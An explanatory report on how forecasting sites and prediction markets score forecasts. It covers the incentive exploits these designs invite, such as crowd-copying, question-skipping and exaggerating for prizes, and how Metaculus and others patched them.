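# How forecasting platforms discovered and patched incentive exploits

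## What forecasting platforms reward, and what counts as an exploit

A forecasting platform is a website that asks people to predict events and rewards them according to what happens. The questions range from elections and inflation figures to football matches and new AI systems. The site combines the answers into a running probability that anyone can see. The idea predates the web. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of the American exchange Kalshi, describes the Iowa Presidential Stock Market, which ran on a university computer network and predicted the vote shares of the 1988 presidential election better than opinion polls did.

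Some sites grade forecasts directly. Participants enter a probability, and once the outcome is known, a formula converts it into points that count towards a rank and sometimes a cash prize. Metaculus, a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit), is one of the two main examples. Its prizes are modest, with $5,000 offered in the current Cup, which runs from late August to the new year (Metaculus, 2026). Bots can also win prizes. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) had a $58,000 pool for them and allowed each user one prize-eligible bot. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that the ten best bots scored only 0.26 points per question less than a team of ten professional forecasters, a gap well within chance.

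The other main example is Good Judgment Open, run by Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the research team that won a forecasting tournament for the American intelligence agencies. Part of the reward on the site is the title of "Superforecaster". *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes how the company recruited Superforecasters from the top 2% of the site's users, provided they had made more than 100 predictions.

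On Manifold, a play-money market built by the start-up Manifold Markets, users spend a currency called mana on shares that pay out if an event happens. They cannot exchange mana for money, so successful traders gain a larger balance and some standing among other users.

Real-money markets sell the same sort of share for dollars. Kalshi was licensed in November 2020 by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, and unlike its predecessors could operate without a cap on stakes. Polymarket, its main rival, settles trades on a blockchain and runs separate American and international sites. PredictIt is an older and much smaller political market. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion, of which about $68 billion involved parlays, bets that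 pay only if several events all happen. In one week of September, Kalshi had 80.5% of trading, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

Very little of this concerns questions that a policymaker would ask. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, screened 6,754 candidate questions from the two big exchanges, and sports made up 95.5% of Polymarket's and 92.2% of Kalshi's. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) put all trading on the midterms at $2.7 billion across both sites, roughly a fiftieth of Kalshi's volume in that single quarter. An exchange that relies on trading fees earns as much from an ignorant trade as from an informed one, so its income gives it only an indirect interest in accuracy.

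### Grading a probability

Suppose a site scored each forecaster by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so that a forecast of 80% earned 0.8 points if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't. This formula would reward exaggeration. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who honestly reports 70% expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, while one who reports 100% expects 0.70. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a similar example, with dice, to explain why the site needs a better scoring rule.

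A proper scoring rule is a better way to reward forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Two such rules are the most common in practice. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic (log) score.

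The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for anything else, so higher is better. Here is how four possible reports fare when the true chance is 70%:

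| Reported probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Expected Brier | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The 0.21 is the average of the two possible scores, weighted by their chances, or 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49. For an overconfident report of 90%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a report of 50%. In general, if the true chance is q and the report is r, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The squared term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals q.

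The two rules differ mostly at the extremes. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by less than 0.01 if the event happens, but worsens it from −4.6 to −6.9 if it doesn't. The Brier score can't exceed 1, however wrong the forecast. Metaculus has revised its formulas over the years, but they are still based on the log score.

This guarantee applies to the expected score on one forecast. Platforms then average scores, compare them with other people's, rank them and pay out based on the ranking. After those steps, an honest report may no longer be the best one.

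### Reading a price

Prediction markets don't need a scoring formula because traders gain or lose money on their forecasts. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No share does the reverse. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance values a Yes share at 40 cents. If the price is 25 cents, they should buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% should buy No shares instead. If the Yes price settles at 63 cents, Kalshi tells its readers to interpret that as a 63% chance.

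Shares are created in pairs. If one person will pay 60 cents for Yes and another will pay 40 cents for No, Polymarket matches them, takes the dollar and issues one share to each. The order book is the list of offers still waiting for a match. Bürgi and colleagues give a real example from Kalshi on May 7, 2025, six days before the US inflation figure for April was published. A trader could buy Yes on "above 0.3%" for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. The No offer came from someone bidding 28 cents for Yes, since 28 and 72 make a dollar. The spread is the gap between the 28-cent bid and the 32-cent asking price.

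Kalshi's page showed a probability of 28%, the price of the last trade. Polymarket would have shown 30% for the same order book, because it uses the midpoint of the spread unless the spread is wider than 10 cents. Buying a single share at 32 cents would have raised Kalshi's figure by four points, even if nobody had learned anything about inflation. Only $33.60 worth of shares was for sale at that price, but another $3,336 worth was for sale at 33 cents.

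An order book works only if people keep posting offers, and on a quiet question they may not. The usual remedy is a market maker, someone who stands ready to buy and sell at all times. Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of Yes and No shares, quotes a price to any trader, and raises the price of Yes by a fixed formula after each purchase of Yes. Traders don't have to wait for a partner, but whoever funds the pool may lose what they put in.

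Economists have shown that the resulting price reflects traders' average belief only under particular assumptions, which Bürgi and colleagues review. If traders bet cautiously, sizing their bets to maximise the logarithm of their wealth, and their beliefs are spread symmetrically, the price equals the average belief. If they instead ignore risk and stake everything they have, a price of p is consistent with any average belief between p² and 2p − p², so a price of 60 cents could mean anywhere from 36% to 84%. Traders who bet more money also have more influence on the price. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that 0.15% of trades, those above 10,000 shares, accounted for about 15% of the shares traded, while the median trade was for 40 shares.

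The theory gives fairly weak guarantees, so the case for trusting prices is mostly empirical, though it is good on the whole. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but there was systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* covers a Vanderbilt study that examined every political market on Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and questioned their reliability. Kalshi's spokesman said the study's method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". A single campaign is also limited evidence, since races decided on the same night tend to surprise forecasters in the same direction.

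Every score and payout depends on resolution, the decision about which outcome occurred. This decision is often easy, but who makes it varies even within one company. According to Polymarket Guide's *Oracles*, staff settle questions on Polymarket's American site. On the international site, anyone may propose an answer and others may dispute it, in which case holders of a crypto token called UMA vote to decide. Automatic data feeds settle bets on cryptocurrency prices. Some questions resolve to neither Yes nor No. Polymarket Guide's *Introduction to Polymarket* explains that a cancelled game, for example, may pay 50 cents to both sides. Traders are therefore predicting how a question will be resolved, which can differ from what actually happens if the question is badly worded.

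### Exploits, errors, frauds and bugs

An incentive exploit is a way to gain a platform's reward without improving its forecasts, and the site's rules may allow it. Sempere and Lawsen give an example. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.16 on a site that ranks people by that average, and she knows the exact chance of the 70% event from the table. She should still skip it, because even a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21, which would worsen her average. By the same arithmetic, she should skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%. The forecasts she does make are honest, but the site never gets her opinion on the uncertain questions, where it would be most useful.

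She could also open duplicate accounts and use them to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. If the platform scores people against the crowd, her score rises while her forecasts stay the same. Unlike question-picking, this involves deceit, but both are incentive exploits because they raise her score under the platform's own formula without making her forecasts any better.

An exploit differs from an honest error in that the person responsible profits from it. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, because long shots won much less often than their prices implied. The people who made those prices wrong lost money by doing so.

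Fraud works by deceiving other participants. In July 2017 an outfit called Delphi Analytica released a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan by 30% to 26%. On PredictIt the price of her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing the day at 70. Sempere and Lawsen cite it as a fake poll that confused bettors. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that its makers wanted notoriety first and a market profit second, while a statement on the pollster's behalf denied any intention to move the market. This kind of fraud is hard to separate from an exploit, since anyone who bet against their own fake poll would also be rewarded for making the forecast worse. But the reward would depend on deceiving other bettors, and the same deception would work on a stock exchange with quite different rules.

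A software bug makes code do something its developers did not intend. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* describes a flaw in the UMA protocol that could have affected Polymarket's contracts, which the auditors resolved together with UMA. Question-picking works even when the scoring code correctly computes the average its designers specified, so to prevent it they have to change the reward itself. In this report, a patch is any change to scoring, payouts, code, rules or enforcement made to address an exploit.

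Operators have good reasons to patch incentive problems even when nobody is cheating. When rewards don't match accuracy, a leaderboard measures something else, such as skill at choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen point out that this harms ordinary users, who treat their scores as feedback and learn the wrong lesson. An operator that recruits from the top of its rankings, as Good Judgment does, will also recruit some of the wrong people.

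Good forecasters, meanwhile, have less reason to stay or to help. There is little direct evidence that they leave, but some that they hold back. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising it was better not to share.

Readers of these forecasts see a percentage but not how it was produced. People have used the platforms to estimate the probability of nuclear war, the course of the coronavirus pandemic and the pace of AI progress. Kalshi tells non-traders that they can look up the price instead of working out a probability themselves. Some experienced readers have lost patience. The blogger Scott Alexander, a long-standing forecasting enthusiast, complained in November 2026 that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria"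 (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

An operator meets these problems roughly in the order it builds the site. It has to choose a score and decide how scores turn into prizes and ranks. If it runs a market, it must also decide how prices form, who supplies the liquidity (the capacity to absorb trades without a large move in price) and what fees to charge. It will want more participants and will probably pay to get them, which attracts duplicate accounts and wash trading, where people trade with themselves or an accomplice to fake activity. Once outsiders quote the market's price, somebody may try to manipulate it. Each question needs careful wording and a trustworthy way to settle it. Eventually, some traders will already know the outcome or be able to bring it about.

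## Choosing a score that rewards honest forecasts

A question on a forecasting site can stay open for months, and people revise their forecasts in that time. An operator that has chosen a proper scoring rule still has to decide which of a person's forecasts to grade. Grading only the last one would be a bad choice, because people would score best by waiting until the day before closing, when most of the news is in, and readers would have few forecasts to look at until then.

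Metaculus overhauled its scoring in October 2016 for this reason. It began to score each forecast for as long as it stood and to average the results over the question's life. As Metaculus' *New scoring system* explains, this rewards people for being right early instead of "just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". If S(T) is a forecaster's score at time T, and the question opens at t₀ and closes at t₁, then:

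final score = 1/(t₁ − t₀) × ∫ S(T) dT, taken from t₀ to t₁

A forecast that stands for a week counts seven times as much as one that stands for a day. The time before a person's first forecast scores zero, so anyone who expects to score above zero has an incentive to start as soon as possible.

Last-minute forecasts now have very little impact, which Metaculus admitted at the time was a drawback. It considered basing a fraction of the score on the final forecast. Until May 2022, the site awarded a 50% bonus at the moment a question closed, then replaced it by multiplying points by 1.5.

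### Questions that can end early

Averaging scores over time can go wrong if the operator chooses the wrong period. For example, a question on whether a prime minister will leave office by April can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. If the site averages over only the days the question was open, an early Yes means that the forecasts from the first few days determine the whole average.

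Good Judgment Open did this when Sempere and Lawsen examined it in 2021, and they proved that this made its rule improper. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it hasn't happened by then, it never will, and the question resolves No at the end of the year. An honest forecaster would say 10% for two weeks and 0% from then on. Below, p stands for the forecast during those first two weeks.

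1. If the event happens, the question closes after two weeks. The forecaster's only forecast was p, so her Brier score is (1 − p)².
2. If it doesn't happen, p stood for just 2 weeks of 52. The other 50 weeks have a perfect score of zero, so her average is (2/52) × p².
3. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives an expected score of 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

This expression is lowest, and so best for her, when p is 74%. The honest report of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, compared with 0.026 for the exaggerated one. Exaggerating adds little to her score if the event doesn't happen, because fifty good weeks dilute the error, whereas the error from an honest 10% counts in full if the event happens.

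Sempere and Lawsen also give a more extreme example, in which something has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They put the best report at 99.86%. That looks like a mistake, since their own formula gives 88%, but even 88% is far above 1%. They point out that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, would have had the same flaw.

The operator can fix this by always averaging scores through the scheduled closing date and giving everyone a score of zero for the days after an early resolution. In the example, the first case then also gets a weight of 2/52, the expected score becomes (2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²], and the best report is 10% again.

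Metaculus does this, and the 2016 overhaul had already addressed a concern about early resolutions. To explain the reason, Metaculus uses the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if she keeps her job, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Without the fix, forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards has an expected score of +68, compared with +36 for an honest forecast. With the fix, the honest forecast has the higher expected score, at +56 compared with +48.

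The drawback of this scoring method is that it confuses users. Someone who correctly predicts an event that happens in the first week of a year-long question gets almost no points for it. According to Sempere and Lawsen, new users expressed surprise so often that Metaculus wrote a help entry about it.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem with IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, during the tournament that made Good Judgment well known, but the other participants voted against a correction. The public site from which it recruits Superforecasters lacked a proper scoring rule, although the private platform where they work has one. It is unclear whether Good Judgment has changed the public site's rule since then.

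It is hard to tell how much harm the flaw did. Sempere and Lawsen give one suggestive example, a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand by April 2021. The crowd's forecast started too high, as the flawed rule would encourage, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated it on purpose. One question is weak evidence, and crowds may overestimate the chance of dramatic news for other reasons.

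The flawed rule may also have affected research. The Good Judgment team found that it could improve its tournament score by "extremizing", or pushing the crowd's combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen show that the rule can reward this even when the original forecast is exactly right. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the answer is certain to be known by the halfway point, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 75%. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the published findings was small. The team's best forecasters beat rival groups by 35% to 72%, far more than the 10% to 20% that the flaw might explain.

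However, no scoring formula can stop forecasters from caring more about points they could earn soon than points they could earn years later. On CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site run by a Washington think tank, a user in the top 1% commented on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. He said that a Yes would soon bring him a lot of points, while a No could only come years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score.

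### Points for people who know nothing

Until late 2023 Metaculus' main score was a running total called points. Metaculus gives the formula for the score at any moment as:

S = a(N) × L + b(N) × B

L is log₂(p/0.5), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast makes L zero. B is the result of an imaginary bet against every other forecaster. The weights on L and B grow with the number of forecasters, N: a(N) = 45 + 15 × log₂(1 + N/30) and b(N) = 30 × log₂(1 + N/30). With 30 forecasters, a is 60 and b is 30. With 210, both are 90, so the bets matter more on popular questions.

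The bets caused the trouble. As Metaculus describes the basic version, a forecaster bets on Yes against anyone with a lower forecast and on No against anyone with a higher one, at odds set by the other person's forecast. Suppose half the crowd says 20% and half says 80%, and a newcomer who knows nothing enters 50%. If the event happens, she wins 0.8 from each person at 20% and loses 0.2 to each person at 80%, for an average gain of 0.3. If it doesn't happen, she loses 0.2 to each person at 20% and wins 0.8 from each person at 80%, for the same average gain. L is zero either way, so she is certain to earn points just by entering a number between the two groups' forecasts.

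The rule is still proper, because properness concerns which number someone should report once they have decided to take part, not whether to take part. Suppose a site adds a flat 15 points to everyone's log score. The bonus is the same whatever number a person enters, so the best number is still the one they believe, but they now have a reason to enter every question on the site.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, calculated the scores for a real question on which the crowd's forecast was 45%. A forecast of 50% earned 13 or 18 points, depending on the outcome. A forecast of 45% earned 29 points if the event didn't happen and 1 point if it did. Someone who agreed with the crowd would expect 0.55 × 29 + 0.45 × 1 = 16.4 points from forecasting 45% and slightly less than 16 from forecasting 50%, so the honest forecast had the higher expected score. But both forecasts earned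 points whatever happened. A more extreme forecast could still lose points, and one of 99% lost 351 if the event didn't happen.

In February 2021, while preparing his weekly review of the pandemic, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found a Metaculus question that offered him points for either outcome. He had joined the site because its crowd gave only a 90% chance that regulators would promptly authorise the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which he thought was far too low. After finding the question, he concluded that he was probably done with the site (Mowshowitz, 2021, *Covid 2/11*). Ross Rheingans-Yoo, another blogger, wrote up the mathematics.

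Alexander reported the dispute the following month in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The critics accepted that the rule was proper but objected that someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour researching one. On PredictIt the same thousand guesses would lose money, because a trader profits only by knowing something the current price doesn't reflect.

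Aguirre, who founded Metaculus, replied on the site's behalf in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (2021). In Alexander's summary, he argued that the site becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, so it makes sense to award a few points for each one. Being right still earned far more. The easiest way to collect the extra points was to copy the crowd's existing forecast, which would not change it. He conceded one side effect, that a thousand identical forecasts would make the crowd look more certain than it was, and Metaculus was working on that problem.

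One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a frequent Metaculus forecaster, defended rewarding participation, arguing that Metaculus exists to collect information for the public and that ranking individuals is secondary. People who work on forecasting often complain that experts make too few numerical forecasts of any kind, and such rewards are a natural response. Mowshowitz doubted that many careless forecasts were worth more than a few careful ones.

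Aguirre's argument works for a crowd that has already reached a sensible forecast, but less well when news arrives. People who copy the crowd for easy points tend not to come back, so their old forecasts slow the average's response as better-informed users update theirs. Sempere and Lawsen made the same criticism and called the resulting forecasts "sticky". Metaculus reduces the problem by giving recent forecasts more weight. Another suggestion on Alexander's blog was to pay for participation through a subsidised market maker, since a trader who merely agrees with the current price gains nothing.

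### Copying the crowd

Copying the crowd is easy, and it is a good strategy because the crowd is hard to beat. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, who was in Metaculus' top 50, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the crowd's median on every question without thinking. They also found that at least one of the top ten users had done worse per question than the crowd.

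In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, a user who ranked fifth on recently resolved questions attributed the rank to having forecast on almost all of them. On 102 yes-or-no questions, this user's average log score was barely better than the crowd's, 0.598 against 0.566 on the scale used there. The user guessed that a bot copying the crowd every day would rank in the top ten.

This mattered more once Metaculus offered money. Its tournament formula of April 2021 compared each forecast with the crowd's median. Metaculus (2022) sets it out, in the tidied-up terms the site adopted that spring:

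- The score at any moment is ln(f/m), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and m is the median probability for it.
- Coverage is the share of the question's life for which the forecaster had a forecast in place.
- A forecaster's "take" is e^(total score) × average coverage, and everyone receives a share of the prize pool in proportion to their take.

Someone who always copies the median has f = m, so every score is ln(1) = 0. Since e⁰ = 1, their take equals their coverage, which can be close to 100%. Most people do worse than the crowd and so scored below zero, which means a score of zero beat most of them. Metaculus calculated that a copying bot would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. If the owner had shared the bot with ten friends, the group would almost certainly have won most of the money.

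In November 2021 Metaculus began hiding the median for a period after each tournament question opened. It could also count coverage only during this period, and by April 2022 it had done so in every tournament with a hidden period. In a worked example with a $1,000 pool, three people and a bot, the bot won $68 when the site hid the median for half the time but counted coverage throughout. It would have won about twice as much if the median had been visible from the start. When only the hidden period counted, the bot had no coverage and won nothing.

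Metaculus acknowledged that a slightly cleverer bot could get round this by entering 50% while the median was hidden, to build up coverage, and copying the median afterwards. Using data from two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that if it hid the median for 20% to 30% of each question's life, such a bot would finish in the bottom half and win very little. This estimate comes from a simulation, and bot writers can adapt, for instance by copying the price of a similar question on another site.

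The site could prevent copying by never showing the median, but its purpose is to publish good forecasts. Instead, it hides the median for an initial period, which limits copying more in tournaments than elsewhere. According to Metaculus, the hidden period on most questions is two or three days by default. That is less than 1% of the time a year-long question is open, so someone who copies the crowd from the fourth day gets nearly all of the crowd's time-averaged score.

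### Baseline and Peer scores

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced points with two separate scores. Its supporting note, *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023), explains why and is unusually frank about what didn't work.

The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Baseline = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

where p is again the probability given to the actual outcome. A report of 50% always scores zero, and a perfect forecast would score +100. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible result is −897.

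The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. It is the average gap between their log score and each other person's, multiplied by 100:

Peer = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ over the other forecasters)

The forecaster can't change the second term, so the best report is still an honest one. Here is how three people would score if they were the only ones to answer a question:

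| Forecast | Baseline if it happens | Baseline if it doesn't | Peer if it happens | Peer if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −39 | +92 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | −11 | +58 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +50 | −150 |

The Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Scores from the older comparison with the median did not. The median is so good that most forecasters had negative scores, and Metaculus found that this put people off tournaments. The company credits Sempere with the idea behind the Peer score.

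This ended the free points on the Baseline score for someone who enters 50% on everything. But someone who copies the crowd still does well, since the crowd's forecasts are usually better than chance and Baseline rankings add up scores over all questions. Metaculus presents it as an advantage that more accurate forecasts mean a higher total.

The Peer score has a subtler gap. It is zero-sum, so forecasters can't all gain points at once, but one who copies a good crowd can still gain points from its weaker members. When the crowd is split between 20% and 80%, as in the earlier example, its log scores average ln 0.4 whichever way the question resolves. A newcomer who enters 50% therefore scores 100 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4) = +22 for certain. Her gain was also certain under the old points, but it now comes from the other forecasters instead of the site. Metaculus explains that the crowd's own forecast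 has a positive Peer score in most cases, so copying it does too.

Scoring forecasters against each other also gives them a reason not to share their reasoning, since sharing it improves their rivals' scores. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of Metaculus' top ten commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. The 2023 overhaul added medals for comments. To reach a rating of 10, for example, a commenter needs ten comments with at least ten upvotes each, so neither many weak comments nor a single popular one will earn a high rating. The medals reward sharing, but they don't make up for the harm it does to a forecaster's relative score.

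### Skipping questions

The operator also has to combine scores across questions, either by averaging them or by adding them up. Averaging encourages people to skip questions, as with the earlier forecaster whose Brier score was 0.16. Sempere and Lawsen prove that any forecast she makes between 40% and 60% is certain to worsen her average, because even the more favorable outcome would give her a score above 0.16.

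Scoring forecasters against each other removes the penalty for answering hard questions, because those questions are hard for everyone. But it gives forecasters a new reason to skip questions the crowd already has right. Suppose everyone else says 95% and a forecaster knows for certain that the event will happen. If she enters 99.9%, the highest value Metaculus allows, her Peer score is about +5, which lowers her average if it was +20. Good Judgment Open also compares people with the crowd, and *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that this encourages them to forecast only where they think they know more than everyone else.

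Adding up the scores solves this, since even +5 increases a total. But it also rewards copying again, because someone who copies the crowd gets a small positive score on every question. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the Brier score too. The error of the average forecast never exceeds the forecasters' average error, so entering the crowd's average is always at least as good as leaving a question blank, even for someone who knows nothing about it.

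Metaculus adds up Baseline scores on one leaderboard and averages Peer scores on another. It describes reaching the second ranking through trial and error. With a plain average, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, the leaders had all answered between 30 and 40, and whenever Metaculus changed the minimum, the leaders clustered just above the new one.

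The platform finally chose to treat anyone who has answered fewer than 40 questions as if they had answered 40, scoring the missing ones as zero. Someone who averages +60 on ten questions is then ranked at 600/40 = +15, behind someone who averages +20 on forty.

This deals with luck better than with skipping. Metaculus conceded that past 40 questions, a forecaster who cares only about the ranking still has a reason to avoid any question that would lower her average. It suggested letting users declare, before their first forecast on a question, whether it should count, or weighting each score by how long the forecast stood. Suppose someone who has answered 40 questions with an average score of +20 joins another halfway through. If she does as well as usual in the remaining half, her time-averaged score on that question is +10, and her plain average drops to 19.8. With weighting, her average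 stays at 20, so she loses nothing by joining late.

Sempere and Lawsen suggested another approach, which is to score people as if they agreed with the crowd on every question they skip. Copying the crowd then gains them nothing, because they would get its score anyway. They also have a reason to correct a bad crowd forecast, because otherwise they share its score. But the first people to forecast a question get no credit for starting the crowd forecast.

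Tournaments have moved towards ranking entrants by total score. Since March 2024, Metaculus has used the sum of each entrant's Peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. By September 2025, it had added weights so that closely related questions could count for less. Without them, one good or lucky insight could be rewarded many times. Prizes introduce further distortions, even when the underlying score is proper.

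### Keeping up with the news

The averaging that Metaculus introduced in 2016 also rewards people for checking the site often. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 50% chance. Halfway through the question, news breaks that makes the event almost certain, and everyone else moves to 99%. If she is on holiday and doesn't update, and the event happens, her Peer score for the second half is 100 × ln(0.5/0.99) = −68, which takes 34 points off her average for the question. Another user can enter the crowd's number, wait for the news and update within the hour, and will score higher than her without exercising any judgement.

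The second user's updates do improve the public forecast, so this isn't quite an exploit. Metaculus defends time-averaging on the grounds that its readers want a forecast that is accurate today. But it also wants to identify people with good judgement about important events, and it admitted that a user may score badly just for lack of time. It did not think that any forecasting platform or market had solved this problem.

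One of its ideas was to grade only the forecast a person has in place when the hidden period ends. Another was to grade the forecast in place when 10% of the question's life has passed. Metaculus has since made the first an official option called the "spot" score, which by default grades the forecast in place when the crowd's forecast becomes visible.

A spot score addresses both copying and constant updating, because forecasters have nothing on the site to copy before the scoring time and don't benefit from updating after it. But this also means they have no incentive to keep their forecasts current while the question remains open, and encouraging that was half the aim of the 2016 change.

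## Awarding prizes and ranks

Under a proper score, an honest forecast has the best expected score. But if a tournament gives its only prize to the top scorer, a forecaster has to beat everyone else to win it, and an honest forecast may be a poor way to do that.

Suppose ten people have already answered 70% in a contest with one question, and an eleventh also believes 70%. If she says 70%, all eleven tie and her chance of winning the prize is about 9%. If she says 100%, she wins outright whenever the event happens, so her chance is 70%. Her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize doesn't depend on her expected score. She would win just as often by saying 71%, and her only reason to go higher is that a rival might say 72%.

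If all eleven think this way, nobody forecasts 70%. In one stable outcome, eight people forecast 100% and three forecast 0%. Each of the eight then has a 0.7/8, or about 9%, chance of the prize, each of the three has a 0.3/3, or 10%, chance, and nobody gains by switching sides. The average forecast is 8/11, or 73%, which is still close to the truth, but the individual forecasts are worthless and the prize goes to someone who happened to pick the right side.

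The best forecaster can be certain to lose. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance and Alice correctly says so, while Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by forecasting above 90% or below 10%, which raises her chance of winning from zero to 50%.

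The standard analysis, Lichtendahl and Winkler's *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), studies two forecasters who care partly about their own score and partly about beating each other. It finds that they should typically exaggerate their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. It also shows how a reader could correct for this with some idea of how competitive the forecasters were.

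A rank can have the same effect as a cash prize. Sempere and Lawsen point out that trying to become a Superforecaster is a different goal from being as accurate as possible.

### A winner who admitted it

The clearest documented case comes from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf won its contest to forecast the American college basketball tournament (Ohio State University, *Andrew Landgraf (Statistics PhD '15) Wins 1st Place Prize*, 2017). He told Kaggle in an interview, quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), that he had built one model of the games and another, based on entries from 2015, of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then simulated the contest 10,000 times and looked for the submission that most often finished in the top five, the places that won prizes.

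Landgraf estimated that his honest probabilities had a 15% chance of reaching the top five, compared with 25% for the pair of entries he chose instead. Some of that gain came from entering twice, which the rules allowed. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, add that such contests waste effort, because people spend time predicting their rivals instead of the events.

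It is hard to say how common this is. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) says that winners have "repeatedly" exaggerated their forecasts, but it cites only Landgraf's interview as evidence. The incentive is documented for Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, but no forecaster on either platform is on record as admitting to exaggeration.

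### Asking more questions

The usual advice is to ask more questions, so that luck averages out and exaggerating forecasts no longer helps. Sempere and Lawsen tested this advice with simulated tournaments.

In one set of simulations with five numerical questions, a forecaster who knew the exact probability distribution behind every answer competed against 30 others who estimated it with errors. When she reported those distributions accurately, she finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a randomly chosen entrant. Moving the center of one forecast by 50 units and changing its spread by 12, on questions whose true spread was about 20, raised her chance to 16.2%. Changing the spread of two forecasts by 10 units raised it to 17.3%. Sempere and Lawsen ran each version 5,000 times, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain, though choosing the best of many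 distortions will have exaggerated it slightly. Distorting a single forecast helped her much less when there were about ten questions.

Their appendix is less encouraging. They simulated a tournament of ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times, with four kinds of forecaster:

- ten skilled and honest people, whose forecasts were slightly off
- ten equally skilled people who exaggerated every forecast a little
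- five equally skilled people who took the question closest to 50% and moved it to 0% or 100% at random
- ten unskilled people, whose errors were up to four times as large on a logarithmic scale

The five forecasters who gambled on one question reached the top five most often. The unskilled forecasters did so next most often, followed by those who exaggerated every forecast, and the skilled, honest forecasters did so least often.

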